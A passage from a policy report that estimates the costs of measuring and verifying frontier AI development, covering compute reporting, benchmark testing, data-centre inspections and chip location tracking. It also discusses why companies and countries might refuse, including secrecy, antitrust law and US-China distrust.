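| | Engineers to maintain the records | 5 per developer | $13.7 million |
| | Government office | 30 people | $13.7 million |
| | Total | | $53 million |
| Verification between two countries, cost to each | Prototype cluster | One | $30 million |
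| | Equipment at data centers | 20 sites at $5 million | $100 million |
| | Racks for re-running samples | 5 at $3 million | $15 million |
| | Engineers and people who try to defeat the devices | 100 people | $46 million |
| | Inspectors | 10 per site | $91 million |
| | Total | | $282 million |

Of the $66,000 per model, $36,000 pays for eight passes through nine benchmarks at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average price. The other $30,000 pays for one run of a capability index, at three times the June price for Fable 5. The most expensive models could cost several times as much to measure, but even tripling the $66,000 for every model would add only $3.2 million to the total.

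The public package would cost what Anthropic spends on compute in under two hours. The domestic package would cost about half a day of that spending, and each country's share of the verification package about two and a half days. After the first year, verification would cost each country about $137 million annually, because the equipment would already be in place. These totals exclude the search for hidden data centers, which intelligence agencies would pay for, and any research or sales companies lose while complying. If the government funded CAISI in full instead of a 30-person office, the domestic total would rise to about $124 million.

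The domestic package would cost each developer about $5.2 million. That is trivial for a frontier company, but the Federal Register notice counted computing companies with revenue of up to $47 million as small businesses, and a company at that limit would have to spend 11% of its revenue. It could still afford the 2024 proposal, which would require 333 hours of work at a total cost of $73,000.

A small country could use published scores for free. For about $1.1 million a year, it could employ two specialists and pay for five index runs of its own, which would let it check those scores and advise its ministers. It could not easily develop verification devices, but if larger countries supplied the designs, monitoring one large site would cost about $10 million in the first year.

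### Keeping the cost down

When releases speed up and tests get harder, the cost increases multiply. If twice as many models came out each year and each cost four times as much to test, the $1.6 million for testing would become nearly $13 million. Testers can save a lot on simple question-and-answer benchmarks. Hugging Face cites a method that cut one benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, and others that used a hundredth of the compute and still ranked models in nearly the same order.

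Savings are smaller for agents, because each task is long. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) proposes using fewer tasks. Hugging Face reports that keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed reduces the work by a factor of 2 to 3.5. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead predicts partway through a task whether the agent will succeed, so testers can stop early. Stopping early would help with benchmarks such as SWE-bench Multimodal, where one pass cost over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models.

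Both methods are better suited to ranking models than to measuring the pace of development, because a ranking can be correct even when the gaps between scores are wrong, and the pace depends on those gaps. A predictor trained on older agents might also wrongly predict failure for a new model that would have recovered from a bad start. *EarlyEval* held up in tests on agents left out of its training data, but those agents were not necessarily much more capable than the rest. A sensible compromise would be to use short tests for most models and the full suite for any model that might set a record.

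Longer tasks raise the cost of both human work and computing. To limit these costs, testers can rely more on experts' estimates of task length or drop the expensive part of a task. For example, a version of PaperBench that asks the model only to write the code, without running the experiments, costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500. But running experiments is a large part of AI research, so the cheaper version measures less of what matters for automating AI R&D.

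The cost of duplicate work is easier to avoid. According to Hugging Face, a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run some of the same models on the same benchmark, then publish only a final score. If they shared their detailed records in a common format, the next group could spend its money on new tests. Some repetition is still worth paying for, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes and doesn't have to rely on a developer's own results.

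Governments could share reports in the same way. If the EU, California and New York each required 333 hours of work a year from a company, the total would be about 1,000 hours, or $220,000. If they accepted one common report and each added its own questions, taking 50 hours to answer, the total would fall to 483 hours. Outside assessors can also cover several companies together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a single exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with a one-month assessment window. A shared method also makes companies' results easier to compare.

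Size thresholds protect small companies, though not perfectly. Caputo says compute thresholds keep the burden on the large companies best able to bear it, but warns that they work less well when progress comes from reasoning methods instead of larger training runs. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argued for thresholds based on performance, partly because compute thresholds could burden open-source projects that have no clear owner. Under performance thresholds, however, someone would first have to test small developers' models. Judging by *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a quick screening test could cost less than $200, but that benchmark covers business tasks and would reveal little about a model's ability to do AI research.

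Del.ays could cost far more than all the auditors. If complying with the rules left 1% of Anthropic's compute unused, the company would waste about $400 million a year, more than seven times the cost of the domestic package. Auditors can avoid most of this cost by reading copies of the records companies already keep to schedule jobs and bill customers, without stopping the jobs. Testers can also start before a release, as Artificial Analysis did with Claude Fable 5.1 in cooperation with Anthropic. A two-week METR evaluation doesn't delay a release if the company would have spent that time preparing for launch anyway.

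Changes to installed hardware could be the largest expense. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. At $300,000 each, they cost $3.75 billion. A device that added 1% to the price of every server would cost the site $37.5 million, and a rule that required replacing the chips could cost the full $3.75 billion. Power meters and network recorders avoid most of this expense because they don't require changes to the servers. Countries that want secure functions built into chips could save money by requiring them only in new purchases, but chips without them would stay in use for years.

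## Why a company or country might refuse

Governments and companies may refuse a measuring tool even when it is cheap. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention after six years of negotiation. American officials said the inspections would risk exposing military and business secrets and would be unlikely to catch a country that cheated.

Existing inspection systems cost little by the standards of the AI industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear safeguards worldwide, and the entire budget of the organization that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention is about €80 million. Disputes over inspections are more often about what the inspectors will see, who built their equipment, and what the other side is doing in the meantime than about money.

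### What inspectors might carry away

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence because it might have helped competitors. Brazil had a similar worry in 2004, when it refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new uranium enrichment plant. Under a compromise, panels hid the machines while inspectors checked the pipes and valves around them. The IAEA needed to know how much uranium went in and out, but not how the centrifuges worked. Similarly, an auditor can count chip-hours without reading the code that ran on the chips.

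The Chemical Weapons Convention calls this kind of compromise managed access. A host may cover equipment, log off computers, and have inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of searching them all. The American chemical industry supported that treaty, but American drug makers opposed routine inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a microbe that fits in a test tube. AI companies are in a similar position, because an inspector could memorize the idea behind a new training method and leave without copying anything.

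Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would do even more damage, because the thief would get the finished model. But testers don't need a copy of the weights, because they can send tasks to a model on the developer's computers and take away only the scores. The remaining danger is a spy misusing an evaluator's account or laptop. IFP wants US agencies to agree on security guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility, which would also make outside access safer.

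Somebody also has to decide what to redact. In the AI Futures Project's plan for published safety research, researchers would ask outside auditors, who would see the full records, for permission to make each redaction beyond a few approved exceptions. This would protect real secrets better than full publication. It would also make it harder for a company to hide embarrassing results than under METR's arrangement, where Anthropic made the redactions.

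Military secrets have not always prevented inspections. Under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. But inspections can also be used for spying. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A government might therefore turn inspectors away even if it has no violation to hide.

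Governments could exempt military data centers, just as the US excludes sites of direct national security significance from its agreement with the IAEA. This would leave a large gap in an AI agreement, because even with chips no faster than H100s, a single 100 MW site could do more than 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough to pass California's threshold for a frontier model. An agreement would at least have to limit the total power of exempt sites, which inspectors could meter from outside.

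### How AI differs from uranium and nerve gas

One objection to inspections is that the US and China don't trust each other, but the blog Continuations points out that the US and the Soviet Union didn't either. Their example shows that rivals can agree on inspections, though AI would be harder to inspect than most weapons.

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspectors should reach the site within about five days. That delay is tolerable because traces of chemicals and particles of uranium can stay on surfaces for a long time. But an operator can delete the records of a training run in seconds, so AI inspectors would need a tamper-proof record made before the dispute began.

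Nuclear inspectors also have a stable threshold to work with. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which a country might make a bomb. But the compute needed for a given AI capability shrinks every year, so negotiators would have to keep revising any limit on compute, and each revision would give a reluctant country another chance to refuse.

### The dispute over tracking chips

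Even finding out which country a chip is in has proved controversial. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the Chip Security Act, which would require companies such as Nvidia to build location verification into advanced chips before exporting them. Its sponsors want to stop chips from being smuggled into China.

In the strictest version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. The test doesn't show what the chip is computing. As drafted, the act would allow facility inspections or company statements instead.

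On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. China's suspicion had some basis. Reuters reported that the bill Rep. Bill Foster originally planned would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft Chip Security Act avoids mandatory kill switches and postpones more invasive measures until after a feasibility study. A Chinese buyer would still have to trust future Congresses not to require such measures.

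American chip makers objected too. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that when he discussed them with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that Nvidia mostly fears losing the trust of overseas customers, and with it market share, so feasibility is probably not the main problem.

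The dispute continued through 2026. In July, China protested a move to put three export control measures into the annual US defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November, the Senate was still considering three chip-security bills for inclusion.

This does not mean that China would refuse all monitoring. The US would learn where its exported chips were, while China would learn nothing about American data centers, and the purpose is to enforce a ban aimed at China. Few governments would accept those terms. An agreement that put the same meters in both countries would treat them equally, but there is no public record of anyone proposing one.

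### Would only the honest slow down?

The economist Christian Catalini, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, saw no reason for China to hold back if American companies did. His worry has a precedent in biological weapons. The US gave up its own in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the world's largest program.

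The Soviet case is a strong argument against relying on promises, and therefore a reason to measure. A company can report its compute without slowing down, and it learns something about its rivals if they report too. The AI Futures Project also suggests that the US could tighten its limits if China adopts similar rules and relax them if China speeds up. The US would then need its own information about Chinese development, which is one reason IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without another country's cooperation.

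China has a related fear, that an agreement would keep its industry in second place. In his September essay, Amodei called for pacing AI worldwide but also asked the US government not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). IFP likewise recommends preparing verification with China while tightening export controls to extend the American lead. A longer lead would give the US more time to manage the risks, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the US wants a slowdown on terms that keep it ahead.

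The best answer to this fear is to let each government enforce the limits within its own borders and allow foreign inspectors to check only a few agreed quantities. China could then decide for itself which companies get chips and what they build, as long as the totals stayed within the limits. This would not settle the dispute over export controls, so negotiators would probably have to discuss the limits and the controls together.

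### Reports in the government's own hands

Companies also have reason to worry about how their own government will use a measurement. In June, the White House used export control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models because, Garekar wrote, there were no AI-specific safety laws. A company that reports a new capability therefore can't be sure which law officials will apply.

A promise of confidentiality may not last. In 1942, Congress lifted the legal protection of US census records. The next year, the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The records supporting a compute disclosure could include transcripts of customers' conversations, which police and intelligence agencies might well want.

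The surest protection is to collect less. A regulator that receives only total chip-hours can't hand over transcripts, even if a later law allows it. If auditors need to read some transcripts, they can do so at the company and take away only their findings. But the government then can't recheck the auditors' work.

Some people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* share these doubts about government. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hopes the governance tools won't become sprawling or excessive, and that John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer companies to design them voluntarily before the government steps in. But a voluntary arrangement between competitors also has legal problems.

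### Antitrust law

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Amodei had asked the US government in his essay to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman had replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs use the request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

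The plaintiffs object to a private agreement to slow down, not to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Reporting one's pace to a regulator is not such an agreement, but sharing the figures with competitors is riskier. A cartel is more stable when its members can check on each other, and they could do so with a shared record of everyone's research compute. The data that would best reassure companies that their rivals had slowed down could therefore also be used as evidence against the companies.

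The plaintiffs are asking for triple damages. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $5 each, the companies would owe $300 million, almost six times the estimated first-year cost of domestic reporting with an audit.

Until 2023, US regulators gave clearer advice about exchanging data. Their guidance for health care, which other industries also used, described surveys of prices and costs that they would not normally challenge. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. Frontier AI companies would struggle to meet the conditions on number and share, because there are so few of them and one or two may have well over a quarter of the compute.

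Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to correct than a law, and it is less likely to shelter ordinary collusion. However, it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit. In 2014, the antitrust agencies issued guidance on sharing information about cybersecurity threats, and Congress added an exemption the following year.

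A company can avoid most of the risk by sending its figures to the government or an independent evaluator instead of its competitors. The evaluator could publish a combined figure after a delay, or report only whether each company had stayed within a limit set by law. Companies would then also have less need to agree on a limit among themselves.

### What governments have said

President Trump has refused to slow AI development, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins", but he has not ruled out measuring it. In September, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, neither of which mentions verification. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the countries to exchange best practices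 for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they tested models the same way, they could at least compare scores, though each would still have to trust the other's results.

China has objected to the terms of American proposals more than to measurement. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should work together on AI. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) also reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security wants a system for managing AI security risks set up faster. Such a system could involve anything from domestic censorship to international safeguards.

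| Government | Stated position or action | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects a slowdown; agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with China | Whether it would admit foreign inspectors |
| China | Rejects chip controls and "fearmongering"; agreed to the same dialogue and channel | Whether it would accept monitoring that applied equally to both sides |
| European Union | Requires developers of the largest models on its market to document training compute, and can test their models | Whether it would support a limit on the pace |
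| States without frontier developers | Some, such as Canada, have signed a voluntary call for outside testing | How many would pay for inspections or take part in them |

Canada, France and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though this is weaker evidence of opposition than an explicit refusal. Google, for example, had already accepted audits under the White House accord in September, so it evidently doesn't reject all outside checks.

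States without frontier developers would risk little from inspections and gain a lot from the results, but they can't force anyone to be inspected. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). China could find a UN body more acceptable than American inspectors. But the body would depend on the two leading countries for access, and neither has offered any.

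### Terms that could make acceptance likelier

Reciprocity has persuaded rivals to accept inspections before. Since 1991, Argentina and Brazil, which both once had secret nuclear programs, have run a joint agency through which they inspect each other's nuclear sites. Bessent has said that he wants relations with China to rest on "balance and reciprocity", but the two countries would have to agree on what that means. The US has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Equal numbers of inspections would therefore cover a far larger share of China's compute, while inspections proportional to compute would require the US to admit about seven times as many.

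An agreement should also require only the information needed to check compliance. If a rule caps capabilities research at 20% of compute, inspectors need to report only whether a country exceeds the cap. The exact share would reveal more about the country's strategy to rivals without making the rule easier to enforce. However, without the exact share, outsiders would not see a country approaching the cap.

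Both sides should be able to take the monitoring equipment apart. Suppose one country supplies 20 power meters, and the other picks 10 at random to dismantle and installs the rest. The chance of finding at least one rigged meter would be 98% if the supplier had rigged five, but only 50% if it had rigged one. The monitoring must therefore be able to detect a violation even if a few meters are rigged. Random dismantling works well for meters, which are fairly cheap, but less well for AI chips, which are expensive and can contain flaws that even an expert might miss.

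Companies are more likely to accept a tool that they already use for their own purposes. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a report that Alphabet tracks the location of its own AI chips to guard against theft. Companies also need records of their chips' work for billing. The AI Futures Project would start with domestic rules and then try to extend them to other countries. By then, engineers would have fixed many of the tools' faults, and officials would know what the tools reveal. But a tool that works domestically, where courts can punish a false report, would still need much stronger protection against tampering before a rival country could rely on it.

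Finally, a country is more likely to join an agreement that it can leave. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. An AI agreement with the same rule would leave less time to react, especially if it had already lasted a while. In Gan's example, a follower that restarts development two years into a pause needs only 5.7 months to catch up. With three months' notice, the leader would have 8.7 months to respond, but only if the follower didn't restart until the notice ran out, so inspectors would have to stay until then.
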